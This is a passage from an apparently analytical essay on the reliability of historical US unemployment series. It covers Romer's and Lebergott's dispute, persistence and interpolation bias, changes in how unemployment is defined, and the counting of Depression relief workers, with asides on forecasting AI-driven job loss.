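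Estimates for single years are uncertain even where the method fits. The equation was off by about half a percentage point in a typical post-war year, even though Romer had estimated it from those years. Since part of each year's error carries over into the next, the typical error would be about 0.7 points by the middle of a decade. Romer advised against using the series where "the actual point estimates of unemployment are crucial". Her warning applies to a forecaster who quotes her 4.0% for 1926 as the normal rate in a technological boom.

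### Romer's evidence that behavior had not changed

The correction works only if, during pre-war slumps, employers kept more workers than their output required and the labor force shrank.

For evidence on employers, Romer relied mainly on a 1984 study by Ben Bernanke and James Powell, which used a monthly survey of manufacturers from 1923 to 1939. It found that output per hour and hours of work rose and fell with production, as they did after the war. An older study by Thor Hultgren, using data that began in 1932, had found the same for output per hour. These results support Romer's assumption for factories, though mostly for years after 1930.

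In her rebuilt data, however, manufacturing caused only about a third of the employment error. The rest came from construction and trade, for which she found essentially no pre-war data. She argued instead that employers in those sectors were unlikely to have become more attached to their workers over time. Construction unions had mainly raised and steadied wages, which might have made firms quicker to lay people off. Shops had come to rely more on workers who were not their household's main earner and who may have had looser ties to their employers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither provides the numerical estimate needed for the correction.

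Romer compared the 33 cities that had more than 200,000 inhabitants in 1930 to see whether a smaller share of the population was in the labor force where unemployment was high. In 1930, a city with an unemployment rate one percentage point higher had a participation rate 0.33 points lower on average. In 1975, a year at about the same stage of the business cycle, the difference was 0.30 points.

The two estimates agree closely, but their standard errors are 0.15 and 0.25. The 1975 data are therefore compatible with a participation rate that falls by 0.8 points or rises by 0.2. For 1977, the same calculation gave a fall of 0.70. Romer described the evidence as "far from conclusive".

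Part of the relationship between participation and unemployment may also come from how the two rates are calculated. The labor force is the numerator of the participation rate and the denominator of the unemployment rate. If census takers counted too many people as workers in one city, participation there would look high and unemployment low, even if the two were unrelated. Romer thought this mattered little, because she was testing whether the relationship had changed, not how strong it was. But the same bias in both years could make two different relationships look alike. Weir cites an earlier study by John Durand, which concluded that the net effect of business cycles on participation before 1940 was uncertain.

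### The objections of Lebergott and Weir

In a draft of her article, Romer wrote that it was straightforward to "impose" the post-war relationship on the earlier data. Lebergott (1986), in a published reply titled *Discussion*, called the verb "unusual but very apt". The corrected series does rely on Lebergott's own figures for all its evidence from before 1930, and everything else in the formula comes from 1948–1982.

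Pre-war figures corrected with post-war relationships can change when statisticians revise the post-war data. Lebergott suspected that some differences between Romer's 1984 and 1985 estimates came from a revision of the Federal Reserve's production index. He also pointed to the federal wage-and-hour law, which came into force between the pre-war and post-war periods. The relationship could have stayed constant only if the law had no effect on it or later changes exactly cancelled the effect.

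Lebergott treated the line between census years as a minor adjustment after Romer told him that it had essentially no trend. That is fair for 1900–1920, but for the 1920s he did not raise one of the stronger objections he could have made.

Weir questioned Romer's rebuilding experiment. Romer's interpolated industry figures matched the household survey in benchmark years, but Lebergott had never tried to match a household survey industry by industry. Employers' records count someone with two jobs twice, while a household survey counts that person once. Weir concluded that the experiment was not a fair test of Lebergott's industry figures. Weir thought its fairness as a test of his national total depended on many things that Romer had not addressed.

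This objection weakens the claim that the rebuilt data are a close copy of the pre-war data. It offers less support for Lebergott's method, because tying employment to output causes the same error whether the estimate counts jobs or people.

Weir concluded more broadly that any exaggeration in the old unemployment and output figures was small compared with the decline in volatility. He also looked at several other measures collected on a consistent basis before and after the war, and all of them showed substantial stabilization. In an unpublished 1985 paper, quoted in Balke and Gordon's *The Estimation of Prewar GNP Volatility, 1869-1938* (1986), he wrote that even a very exaggerated adjustment to Lebergott's figures could not make the early 20th century as stable as the century's third quarter.

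Part of the disagreement is about which post-war years to use. The standard deviation of official unemployment was 1.10 points in 1948–1973 but 1.58 in 1948–1982. Romer's corrected pre-war series, at about 1.4, is more volatile than the shorter period and less volatile than the longer one. Her figures therefore also show some stabilization if the comparison stops before the oil shocks.

Weir later published his own estimates in *A century of US unemployment* (1992), whose subtitle includes the phrase "evidence for stabilization". They became the standard figures in the 2006 edition of *Historical Statistics of the United States*, where Carter's table *Labor force, employment, and unemployment* draws on them.

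### Evidence from individual workers

The most direct challenge to Romer's assumption came two decades later, in James and Thomas's *Romer revisited* (2007). They used evidence on the unemployment of individual American men to estimate how strongly unemployment responded to the business cycle. Their Okun coefficient was −0.65 for the 1890s and −0.32 for the 1960s, which means a given fall in output raised unemployment about twice as much in the 1890s.

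The two ways of quoting this coefficient are easy to confuse. The figures of James and Thomas, like those of Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016), in *Okun's Law*, are points of unemployment per one percent of output. Arthur Okun's original relationship runs in the other direction, as does the version that Romer quotes. As Sutch writes it, with Y for output and U for the unemployment rate:

percentage growth in Y = a − b · (change in U)

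The constant a is the growth rate at which unemployment stays the same, and b is the extra output growth that goes with a one-point fall in unemployment. Okun put b at 3, and later estimates put it at about 2. In the first convention, a larger number means that unemployment responds more strongly to output. In the second, it means that unemployment responds less. Leaving out the minus signs, the estimates compare as follows:

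| Estimate | Points of unemployment per 1% of output | Percent of output per point of unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| James and Thomas, 1890s | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| James and Thomas, 1960s | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Okun's original estimate, in Sutch | 0.33 | 3 |
| Later estimates, in Sutch | 0.5 | 2 |

Dividing one by the coefficient converts between the columns only approximately. Economists estimate the two versions with different regressions, and the coefficients are exact reciprocals only if the regressions fit the data perfectly.

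James and Thomas give two reasons for the change. First, productivity began to rise in booms and fall in slumps, as happens when employers keep workers they don't currently need. Second, wives and children in the earlier period tended to look for work when the main earner lost a job, so they added to the labor force in slumps, but later more of them gave up looking. If that is right, Lebergott's straight-line labor force was too small in the slumps of the 1890s. That alone would have made him understate unemployment, whereas Romer thought he had overstated it.

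This only partly supports Lebergott's method. The coefficient of 0.65 is well below the value of nearly one implied by tying all employment to output. The estimate also covers only men and compares a decade of depression with a decade of mostly low unemployment. Estimating an Okun coefficient also requires a measure of output, and economists disagree about output before the First World War as well.

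Romer's evidence may conflict less with James and Thomas's than their conclusions do, because the two sets of evidence cover different years. James and Thomas cover 1884–1914 and 1962–1973. Romer's factory surveys begin in 1923, and her city comparison uses 1930. Employers and families could have behaved in the old way before the First World War and in roughly the modern way by the mid-1920s. If so, a single formula for 1890–1930 would be wrong for at least part of the period.

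It is also unclear whether the relationship has been stable since the war. Ball and colleagues find it fairly stable in the United States since 1948, but with a coefficient that varies substantially among advanced economies. *Unboxing Okun's Relation Between Economic Growth and Unemployment Rate* (Peláez-Herreros, 2025) finds that the US relationship varied between 1948 and 2024, mainly because of changes in output per hour and hours per worker. Changes in these two quantities could also cause errors in Lebergott's employment estimates.

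The choice of coefficient has a large effect on a forecast. If an AI scenario includes a slump in which output falls 5% below its trend, unemployment rises by 1.6 points under the 1960s coefficient and by more than 3 points under the 1890s one. Neither estimate is an artifact of Lebergott's interpolation, so correcting the old data would not remove the difference. The forecaster has to decide which labor market the future one will resemble.

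### A British series rebuilt from the original sources

Researchers can sometimes correct an old series without borrowing relationships from a later period. Britain's official unemployment figures for the decades before the First World War came from the Board of Trade, a government department, which relied on trade unions' reports about their members. Boyer and Hatton (2002), in *New Estimates Of British Unemployment, 1870 1913*, built a new index from similar sources. They added industries the Board had left out and allowed for short-time working, in which employers cut hours instead of jobs. They also weighted each industry by its share of the labor force in the census, so that a well-documented industry no longer counted for more than its size justified.

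The new index of industrial unemployment is generally higher than the Board's but less volatile. Boyer and Hatton concluded, as Romer had, that the familiar figures exaggerated the swings, but they used evidence from the period itself. Their result shows that a historical series can exaggerate volatility because of the industries it covers, regardless of what employers do in a slump. It does not show that Romer was right about the United States, where the old series had different faults.

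The British revision also affects the long-run level of unemployment, which Romer's correction hardly changed for 1900–1930. If unemployment before 1914 was higher than the official index indicated, later rates look less unusual. Boyer and Hatton adjusted their industrial figures to cover the whole economy and joined them to later data in a series for 1870–1999. A forecaster who compares modern British unemployment with the old Board of Trade index is comparing different groups of workers and will probably overstate any long-run increase.

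### The same dispute about output

Romer made a similar argument about gross national product (GNP), the total value of the goods and services that a country's residents produce. The annual data for the late 19th century mostly cover goods. Simon Kuznets, who built the standard early series, estimated the rest by assuming that sectors such as transportation and distribution rose and fell in proportion to the goods they handled. Romer objected to this for the same reason she objected to Lebergott's similar assumption about jobs. She estimated how closely total output followed the output of goods in 1909–1928 and applied that relationship to earlier years.

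Balke and Gordon divide pre-war volatility by post-war volatility, so a ratio of 1 means no stabilization. For 1872–1914 against 1950–1980, the ratio is 1.98 in the conventional figures and 1.17 in Romer's series. When they extend the pre-war period to 1928, her ratio rises to 1.35. They consider it inconsistent to leave out the First World War and the slump of 1920–21 while keeping the Korean War and the first oil shock in the post-war period.

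For their own estimates, Balke and Gordon added data on railroad freight and construction. They obtained ratios between 1.43 and 2.16, depending on the data and methods. They also noticed that the uncorrected figures for goods output and railroad freight volume were each about a third more volatile before 1929 than after the war. These comparisons don't depend on a regression, though they leave out most services.

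Balke and Gordon (1989), in *The Estimation of Prewar Gross National Product*, used direct measures of construction, transportation and communications for 1869–1908. They compared two methods of combining such data. One estimates total GNP from a few related series, using a relationship observed in later years. The other adds up the sectors and estimates only those with no data, so it allows for changes in the size of each sector. They preferred the second method and found that real GNP was, on average, as volatile as in the traditional figures, although some cycles became smaller and others larger. They also found that prices were no more volatile before the war than after it.

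Romer's companion paper, *New Estimates of Prewar Gross National Product and Unemployment* (1986), examined how her two new series moved together. The two series cannot independently test her assumption, because she had corrected the unemployment figures with a post-war pattern. Any resemblance to the post-war Okun relationship would partly result from that correction.

### What is settled and what is not

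It is reasonably certain that Lebergott's method exaggerates swings in unemployment if employers keep surplus workers in slumps, and that correcting for this hardly changes the average for 1900–1930. The size of the exaggeration before 1930 is unsettled because it depends on how pre-war employers behaved. The worker-level evidence, Weir's other measures and the output data all suggest that some of the stabilization was real. Unemployment probably did become less volatile after the war, but by less than comparing Lebergott's series with the official one implies.

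Users of these data still have to choose a series, though the publisher of a chart has often chosen one for them. For 1929, Lebergott's unemployment rate is 3.25%, Romer's is 4.61%, and Weir's, as Sutch quotes it from *Historical Statistics*, is 2.9%. A forecast that uses swings in pre-war unemployment should give results for more than one series.

For some years, evidence from the period favors one series over the other. For 1921, the worst slump between 1900 and the Depression, Lebergott's unemployment rate of 11.7% is probably closer to the truth than Romer's 8.7%. Romer's rate rises by 3.6 points from 1920 to 1921, which is about 1.5 million more people out of work in a labor force of a little over 40 million. But Willford King's survey of employers implied that employment fell by 3.2 million over the same period. Both figures can be right only if more than half of the people who lost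 their jobs left the labor force, which is far more than Romer's own city comparison suggests.

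## How long high unemployment lasts in the historical series

Lebergott and Romer disagreed mainly about how high unemployment rose in a slump. The claim that joblessness always fades is about persistence, which is how much of that rise remains in later years. A historical series can exaggerate how high unemployment rose in every slump and still be right about how long it stayed high, or the reverse, so persistence has to be checked separately.

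### Measuring persistence

A common measure is first-order autocorrelation, the correlation between each year's value and the value of the year before. With u for the unemployment rate and m for its average over the period, the formula is:

r = sum of [u(t) − m] · [u(t−1) − m], divided by the sum of [u(t) − m]²

Suppose unemployment over six years is 4, 5, 7, 8, 7 and 5%. The average is 6%. Multiplying each year's deviation from the average by the next year's gives products that add up to 4, and the squared deviations add up to 12, so the autocorrelation r is 4/12, or 0.33. If the same values come in the order 4, 8, 5, 7, 5, 7, the squares still add up to 12 but the products add up to −9, so r is −0.75. The two sequences are equally volatile, but high unemployment tends to last into the next year only in the first.

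Romer calculated autocorrelations for Lebergott's series, for the official post-war rate and for her five rebuilt post-war series:

| Series | One year apart | Two years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Lebergott, 1900–1930 | 0.254 | −0.255 |
| Official, 1948–1982 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
| Rebuilt, benchmarks from 1948 | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Rebuilt, benchmarks from 1949 | 0.633 | 0.334 |
| Rebuilt, benchmarks from 1950 | 0.357 | −0.084 |
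| Rebuilt, benchmarks from 1951 | 0.409 | −0.060 |
| Rebuilt, benchmarks from 1952 | 0.395 | −0.001 |

If unemployment is four percentage points above its average, Lebergott's pre-war figures imply that about one point of the excess remains a year later, while the official post-war figures imply that 2.3 points remain. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the labor market recovered much faster before the war.

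Part of that difference comes from the method. The rebuilt series average 0.46, compared with 0.579 for the official series over the same years. Romer concluded that the real increase in persistence was about half the apparent one, though it is nearer two-thirds on the one-year figures alone. But the rebuilt series range from 0.357 to 0.633 depending on their benchmark years, which are the only difference between them. With benchmarks starting in 1949, the old method makes post-war unemployment look more persistent than it was. Nobody knows which set of benchmark years best matches Lebergott's, so Romer left the overall pattern "as an unresolved issue".

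With only thirty-odd observations, these estimates would be imprecise even if the data were perfect. The standard error of an autocorrelation is usually approximated as the square root of (1 − r²)/n, where r is the autocorrelation and n is the number of years. That gives about 0.17 for Lebergott's figure and 0.14 for the official one. The difference between them, 0.325, is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the difference between Lebergott's figure and the rebuilt average is smaller than its standard error.

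A single year can also move the result. Unemployment jumped in 1930, the last year of the pre-war period, so the calculation includes the jump but not the even worse year that followed. Without 1930, Lebergott's autocorrelation rises from 0.25 to 0.32. For Romer's corrected series the same calculation gives 0.28 with 1930 and 0.42 without it. (The post-war period ends on a peak too, in 1982.)

### Fast and slow recoveries before 1930

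An autocorrelation averages over slumps that ended in very different ways. Another approach is to take each large rise in unemployment, from a low to the next peak, and work out how much of it remained two years after the peak. Romer's table of both series gives these results:

| Low, peak and two years later | Lebergott | Romer's corrected series |
|---|---|---|
| 1892, 1894, 1896 | 74% | 96% |
| 1906, 1908, 1910 | 66% | 89% |
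| 1913, 1915, 1917 | 7% | 13% |
| 1919, 1921, 1923 | 10% | 32% |

Two of the four rises in unemployment had mostly reversed after two years. One of those recoveries, from 1915 to 1917, coincided with European war orders and then American entry into the war, so 1921–23 is the only fast peacetime recovery in the table. The low autocorrelation is also calculated for 1900–1930, which excludes the long slump of the 1890s.

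The 1910 figures call for caution because Lebergott may have scaled up that year's census count too far. If he did, the recovery from the panic of 1907 was faster than it looks. Romer's formula lowers the 1908 peak but leaves 1910 unchanged, so an even larger share of the rise in unemployment appears to remain in 1910.

The old method can also make a recovery look too fast, as it does after the recession of the mid-1970s. The official unemployment rate rose from 4.9% in 1973 to 8.5% in 1975, and 61% of that rise remained in 1977. In the five rebuilt series, between 21% and 38% remained. Employers hire late in a recovery, so a compiler who assumes that employment moves with output will show jobs returning too soon.

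Benchmarks contribute to the same bias. Romer's rebuilt rates equal the official ones in every benchmark year, so an error that builds up after one benchmark has to disappear by the next. Such temporary errors tend to make a series look less persistent than it is.

### The 1930s

The largest recorded fall in U.S. unemployment came after the Depression. In *Are Depression-Era Employment Swings Overstated?*, Lecznar, Romero and Sarte (2012) asked whether it was as fast as it looks. They wrote the paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond when unemployment was falling slowly after the 2007–09 recession and some people took the Depression as evidence that high unemployment need not last.

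Romer had not corrected any year after 1930, because Lebergott's methods were most consistent between 1900 and 1930. Lecznar and colleagues applied her coefficients to the later years as well:

| | Lebergott | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| 1933 | 25.2% | 19.2% |
| 1939 | 17.2% | 15.2% |
| 1943 | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The correction cuts both the rise and the fall by about 40%. It implies that Lebergott overstated job losses between 1929 and 1933 by about 4.3 million and job gains between 1934 and 1943 by about 4.6 million.

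These figures are less reliable than Romer's own. The corrected rate for 1929 is 5.9%, while Romer's series, which is based on the same coefficients, has 4.6%. The correction for 1943 is a more serious problem, because the monthly household survey was running by then and also put unemployment at 1.9%. The survey measured that rate directly, so there was no interpolation error for the formula to remove. The survey shows unemployment falling from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.9% in 1943, a drop of 12.7 points in three years, while the corrected series shows a drop of only 8.8 points in four years.

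The rapid fall was therefore mostly real, but it is poor evidence that labor markets recover by themselves. The armed forces grew by more than eight million people between 1940 and 1943, about as many as had been unemployed in 1940, and war production needed millions more. Before mobilization, unemployment had come down slowly. In 1939, six years after the peak, 64% of the rise since 1929 remained in Lebergott's figures and 70% in the corrected ones. The correction makes the Depression shallower without making it shorter. (Both versions count people on government relief projects as unemployed, which matters a great deal for the late 1930s.)

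### A test for whether unemployment returns to its average

Nelson and Plosser (1982) provide the best-known statistical evidence that unemployment comes back down after it rises. In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, they tested whether shocks to 14 long annual US series, including output, employment, prices and wages, ever fade. They could reject the hypothesis that shocks are permanent only for unemployment.

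Their test estimates how much of this year's value carries over to the next. In its simplest form the equation is:

u(t) = a + ρ · u(t−1) + a random shock

If ρ is 1, a shock raises every later value by its full amount. Economists call such a series a random walk or say it has a unit root. If ρ is below 1, the series returns to its average. The test checks whether the estimate of ρ is too far below 1 for chance to explain.

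Rejecting a ρ of 1 gives little information about how long unemployment takes to return to its average. With a ρ of 0.7, half of a rise in unemployment is gone in about two years. With a ρ of 0.9, that takes six and a half years. The difference matters to someone who loses a job at the start of the slump, even though unemployment returns to its average in both cases. The result also rules out only an extreme possibility that few people would defend, because an unemployment rate has to stay between 0 and 100% and so can't drift indefinitely as a random walk can.

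The unemployment series in Quantargo's *Nelson & Plosser original data set* runs from 1890 to 1970. Fifty of its 81 years come before the household survey, and errors in reconstructed figures tend to fade by the next benchmark. Some of the series' return to its average may therefore come from how the figures were reconstructed. The series is still far more persistent than Lebergott's figures for 1900–1930. Nelson and Plosser reported a first-order autocorrelation of 0.75, three times Romer's figure for the shorter period. The longer period includes the depressions of the 1890s and the 1930s.

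Failing to reject a ρ of 1 is weak evidence too. In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, Rudebusch re-examined the 1982 results by working out how the tests behave in samples this small. For many of the series, the tests could not distinguish between two models that imply very different persistence. So the test does not establish whether a shock to total employment lasts forever or fades.

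### Whether interpolation hides or creates persistence

Economists have also asked whether the low persistence of pre-war output is an artifact. Their measure is usually the variance ratio, which compares changes over a long interval of s years with changes over one year:

V = variance of the s-year change ÷ (s × variance of the one-year change)

In a pure random walk, each year's change is independent, so the variances add up and V is 1. V is below 1 if shocks partly reverse, because changes over long periods are then smaller than they would be if yearly changes were independent, and above 1 if changes tend to continue in the same direction.

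In 1990 the economist A. Jaeger simulated a 50-year series resembling a random walk, kept every tenth value and interpolated the rest. Over 500 repetitions, the interpolated series were less persistent on average than the originals. In *Interpolation and Shock Persistence of Prewar U.S. Macroeconomic Time Series* (2022), Dezhbakhsh and Levy pointed out that Jaeger's estimates were very imprecise, with ranges from 0 to above 2 or even 3. They then confirmed mathematically that persistence falls in the same model. Four years later they proved that linear interpolation raises persistence in all five models they examined.

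Both results are correct, because they apply to different procedures. The 2022 calculation, like Jaeger's simulation, added a padding term to each interpolated year, equal to the random disturbance that had actually hit the series in that year. The 2026 paper uses a straight line without the padding. Dezhbakhsh and Levy explain in a footnote that adding the padding meant assuming the compiler knew the true process behind the data, which they now consider unrealistic.

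An invented example shows why the padding matters so much. A quantity stands at 0 in one benchmark year, rises permanently by 10 in the fifth year after it, and is still at 10 at the next benchmark:

| Year | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight line | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Straight line with padding | 4 | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Straight-line interpolation turns a sudden jump into ten small steps in the same direction, so each rise is followed by another. Padding restores the jump for only one year, so a permanent change looks like a temporary spike. For a random walk with benchmarks ten years apart, straight-line interpolation raises V from 1 to 6.7, while padding lowers it to a little under 0.5.

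*Periodic properties of interpolated time series* (Dezhbakhsh and Levy, 1994) found that interpolation raises the autocorrelation of a series that returns to a trend. Jaeger had found the opposite for a random walk, so Dezhbakhsh and Levy concluded that the direction of the bias depends on the true process, which made any test on interpolated data suspect. The 2026 paper finds that plain interpolation raises persistence in random walks as well as in series that return to an average. The padding therefore explains the disagreement better than the type of series does.

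For output, Dezhbakhsh and Levy conclude that pre-war shocks were probably even less persistent than the published figures show. They add that other countries also interpolated their early figures, yet pre-war output in Sweden and the United Kingdom does not have the low persistence of the American series. *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP* uses Romer's revised data for the United States and still finds that output shocks faded before the Second World War and lasted much longer afterward. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that recoveries in output really became slower, but only to the extent that the models resemble the real economy and the compilers interpolated in straight lines.

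These results don't apply directly to Lebergott's unemployment rate, because he tied much of his employment series to output. He added output's gap from its trend to a straight line, which resembles padding because it restores some movement between benchmarks. But unlike the padding in the 2022 model, the gap lasts as long as output stays away from its trend. It also contains output's movements instead of the true movements of employment, so neither proof covers this case. The best available evidence is Romer's rebuilding experiment, in which four of the five series were less persistent than the official rate. Lebergott's method therefore probably makes pre-war unemployment look too quick to recover, even though straight-line interpolation probably makes pre-war output look too persistent.

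### Slow recoveries in modern data

The strongest evidence that high unemployment can last comes from years with good surveys. *Amerisclerosis?* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Koustas, 2013) compares the United States with Western Europe after 1979. Unemployment rose by about four percentage points in both places by 1983. By 1987, job growth had reversed the whole rise in the United States, but the West European average had fallen by only half a point. Nearly a decade after the slump began, that average was still three to four points above its late-1970s level.

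Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a temporary shock raises unemployment for a very long time or permanently. The persistence of unemployment varied within countries as much as between them. For example, unemployment was much more persistent in the south of Belgium than in the north, although both had the same national government. Europe and the United States probably experienced the same shocks, so a forecaster who looked only at the size of the initial rise in unemployment would have predicted similar recoveries.

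Unemployment fell more slowly after the US recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007 than after earlier postwar recessions. In the average recession from 1948 to the early 1980s, unemployment peaked about a year after the recession started, and half of the rise had reversed a year later. After the recession that began in 2007, unemployment took two years to peak, and only a quarter of the rise had reversed two years after that.

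Coibion and colleagues estimated persistence over successive 30-year periods of quarterly data. The share of a shock that carries over from one quarter to the next rose from about 0.92 in the period ending in early 1980 to 0.97 in the one ending in 2011. This lengthens the time it takes half of a shock to fade from about two years to more than five. Over a full year, the shares are roughly 0.72 and 0.89, which can be compared with Romer's annual figures. Romer's post-war period ends in 1982, before most of the increase in persistence.

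The cause of the slower recoveries is unclear. The effects of a financial shock lasted about as long as those of a change in interest rates, and government policy explained only part of the slowdown. Coibion and colleagues estimated that declining trust between people could account for all of it, but the aging of the population should have more than offset that effect. They expected slow recoveries to continue, but in the next one the official unemployment rate fell quickly, from 14.8% in April 2020 to 3.9% in December 2021.

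Much of that difference comes from the kind of unemployment involved. In 2020 most of the newly unemployed were on temporary layoff, and many went back to their old employers when businesses reopened. Figura (2011) found in *Have Cyclical Movements in the Unemployment Rate Become More Persistent?* that the earlier slowdown was concentrated among people who had lost their jobs permanently. After removing slow trends and short-term noise from the unemployment rate for 1951–2007, Figura found that the effect of a shock lasted about six quarters before the late 1980s and about twelve afterward.

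Almost all of the increase came from unemployed people taking longer to find work. The rate at which workers lost or left jobs behaved much as before. Employment became more persistent in construction, manufacturing, trade and transportation, business services, and leisure and hospitality, so the decline of a single sector can't explain the change.

Workers replaced by a machine or a program are permanent job losers too, since their employer will not call them back. The fast recovery of 2020–21 is therefore a poor guide to how long they would be out of work. The slower recoveries between 1990 and the early 2010s are a better guide, although most people who lost jobs in those recessions had not been replaced by technology either.

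## Who is counted as unemployed

How fast unemployment fell after 1933 depends partly on whether the two or three million people working on government relief projects are counted as employed. Lebergott counted them as unemployed, but today's rules would count most of them as employed. Who is counted also matters for AI forecasts. If the people whose work disappears retire, go back to school or give up looking, the unemployment rate can stay nearly flat because they aren't counted as unemployed.

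### From a usual occupation to last week's activity

From 1870 to 1930, US census takers recorded "gainful workers", people with an occupation that earned money or helped to produce goods for sale. A bricklayer who had been idle all winter still had a trade, so he counted as a gainful worker. Their number served as the measure of the labor force, and in most of these censuses, census takers also asked which gainful workers were out of work.

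This approach made sense when nearly all men worked or wanted to and most women worked at home, as Card explains in *Origins of the Unemployment Rate*. It left out people looking for their first job, because they had no occupation to report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* (2009), 213,000 of the 2.45 million people unemployed in 1930 by the later definition were new workers. The old method may have counted some of them. *Statistical Measures of the Labor Force* (Long, 1958) cites the argument that many young people had already learned an occupation at school, from their parents or in odd jobs. Historians also disagree about how often census takers recorded retired and disabled people as workers.

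How unemployment statistics count new workers matters for comparisons with AI, because pre-war figures are least reliable for people early in their careers, and the payroll data Barr cited suggest that this group is being hurt first.

The 1930 census came close to measuring technological unemployment directly. People without a job had to give a reason, and "machine introduced" was one of the examples on the form. The individual forms have disappeared, and only the Census Bureau's tables survive.

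The modern definition of unemployment was developed during the Depression. In November 1937, mail carriers interviewed households on a sample of postal routes for the Census Bureau. They asked whether each person had worked during a given week and, if not, whether the person wanted work, was able to work and was actively looking. Anyone who had worked or was looking was counted in the labor force, even without a usual occupation. The monthly household survey and the 1940 census adopted the same approach.

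Counting people by their activity in a single week also leaves out discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none. The monthly survey at first counted them as unemployed. In July 1945 a new questionnaire dropped the question about why people weren't looking, and the official unemployment rate has excluded discouraged workers ever since. The rate also leaves out people who have some work but want more, who made up 10.2% of the labor force in the 1937 survey. Clarence Long, who later wrote the 1958 guide to these statistics, complained in 1942 that the new measure was "not unemployment at all".

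When the Census Bureau converted the 1930 figures to the new definition, its count of the labor force fell by a net 1.2 million people, or about 2.5%. Most of the people affected were at the edges of the labor force, such as first-time job seekers, seasonal workers and retired people.

### The same definition with different questions

The way interviewers ask their questions can matter more than the definition. In April 1950 the census and the monthly survey used the same concept of the labor force, but Long notes that the census total was 3.5 million lower. That gap is almost three times the adjustment for the change of concept in 1930.

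The household survey's data also have a break in January 1994, when the survey switched to a new questionnaire and more modern ways of collecting answers, as Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb describe in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*. To estimate the effect in advance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a parallel survey from July 1992 to December 1993, with about a fifth as many households as the regular one. The Bureau compared the two surveys' results for 1993 and expected the new methods to raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points.

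Financial Advisor's *What's Really Wrong With the Unemployment Rate* attributes most of this to a change in wording. Interviewers had asked whether people did "any work at all", apart from work around the house. The new question asked about work "for pay", which increased both the number of women classified as employed and the number classified as unemployed.

In the 1993 labor force, 0.45 percentage points was nearly 600,000 people. The estimate came from a trial before the 1994 changeover, so the actual break in the published series could have been larger or smaller. Anyone who compares unemployment before and after 1994 to find the effect of computers still has to allow for a possible artifact of about half a percentage point.

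### Relief workers in the 1930s

During the Depression, the federal government hired millions of unemployed people, mostly for construction. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) was the largest employer, and the Civilian Conservation Corps hired young men. Government statisticians counted these workers as unemployed. Lebergott did the same, explaining that Americans were concerned with "lack of regular work". He noted that Germany had counted people in its labor camps as employed.

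Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, called this a major conceptual error. Relief jobs took 24 to 40 hours a week and paid roughly the going wage, although a year's pay came to only about half of what the average full-time employee earned. Someone who accepted such a job and stopped searching would be employed under the rules of the monthly survey. Darby therefore moved federal relief workers from the unemployed to the employed:

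| Year | Federal relief workers, millions | Unemployment rate, Lebergott | Unemployment rate, Darby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 0.5 | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| 1934 | 2.5 | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| 1935 | 2.6 | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| 1936 | 3.7 | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| 1937 | 2.7 | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| 1938 | 3.6 | 19.1% | 12.5% |
| 1939 | 3.2 | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1940 | 2.8 | 14.6% | 9.6% |

From 1932 to 1936, unemployment fell by 14 percentage points in Darby's figures, twice as much as in Lebergott's. High unemployment also looks much less persistent in Darby's figures, where only 38% of the rise since 1929 remained in 1939, compared with 64% in Lebergott's.

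Darby still counted people on state and local work relief as unemployed, because they usually worked only a few hours a week. He acknowledged that a strict reading of the modern rules would count them as employed too, which would lower the 1933 rate to 20.9%.

Darby wanted to defend the theory that an economy returns to full employment unless new shocks disturb it. The slow recovery in the standard figures was the main evidence against that theory. But counting relief workers as employed supports the theory only if ordinary employers would otherwise have hired them. Darby thought the figures looked as they would if relief jobs had displaced private ones.

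Kesselman and Savin (1978) replied in *Three-and-a-Half Million Workers Never Were Lost* that relief work had not fully displaced other jobs. They argued that far more people wanted jobs than could find them, that many of the unemployed were much like those on relief, and that weak sales limited how many workers firms could use. Under those conditions, a firm that lost a worker to the WPA could easily replace them, and closing the WPA would mostly have added to the unemployed.

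Later evidence on displacement is mixed. Benjamin and Wallis (1981), in *Public Relief and Private Employment in the Great Depression*, compared places with different amounts of federal relief and rejected the hypothesis that relief reduced private employment. *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* used monthly data for major cities and found that private employment fell after work relief increased. That result supports some displacement, but Darby's account of the recovery holds only if each relief job displaced close to one private job.

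Darby's series better measures how many people had no work, but Lebergott's better tests whether labor markets absorb displaced workers by themselves, because the government created the relief jobs when ordinary employers weren't hiring enough. A public jobs program created in response to AI would raise the same problem, because unemployment would fall whether or not private employers had found new uses for labor. Carter's table in *Historical Statistics* lists federal emergency workers in a separate column, so users can choose how to count them.

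The 1937 survey by mail carriers put unemployment at 20.2% if relief workers are counted as unemployed and 16.4% if they are not. Both rates are higher than the matching annual figures in the two series for 1937 and 1938. The survey took place in November, after a recession had begun, which explains part of the gap with the 1937 figures. Lebergott suspected that people also report unemployment more readily in a depression.

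### The shrinking farm sector

Because farm families with too little to do still count as employed, Lebergott published a second rate alongside the usual one. It expressed the unemployed as a percentage of nonfarm employees, including those out of work. These are his preliminary figures from 1957:

| Year | Unemployed, share of the labor force | Unemployed, share of nonfarm employees |
|---|---|---|
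| 1900 | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| 1908 | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| 1921 | 11.9% | 16.9% |
| 1933 | 24.9% | 35.3% |
| 1954 | 5.0% | 6.3% |

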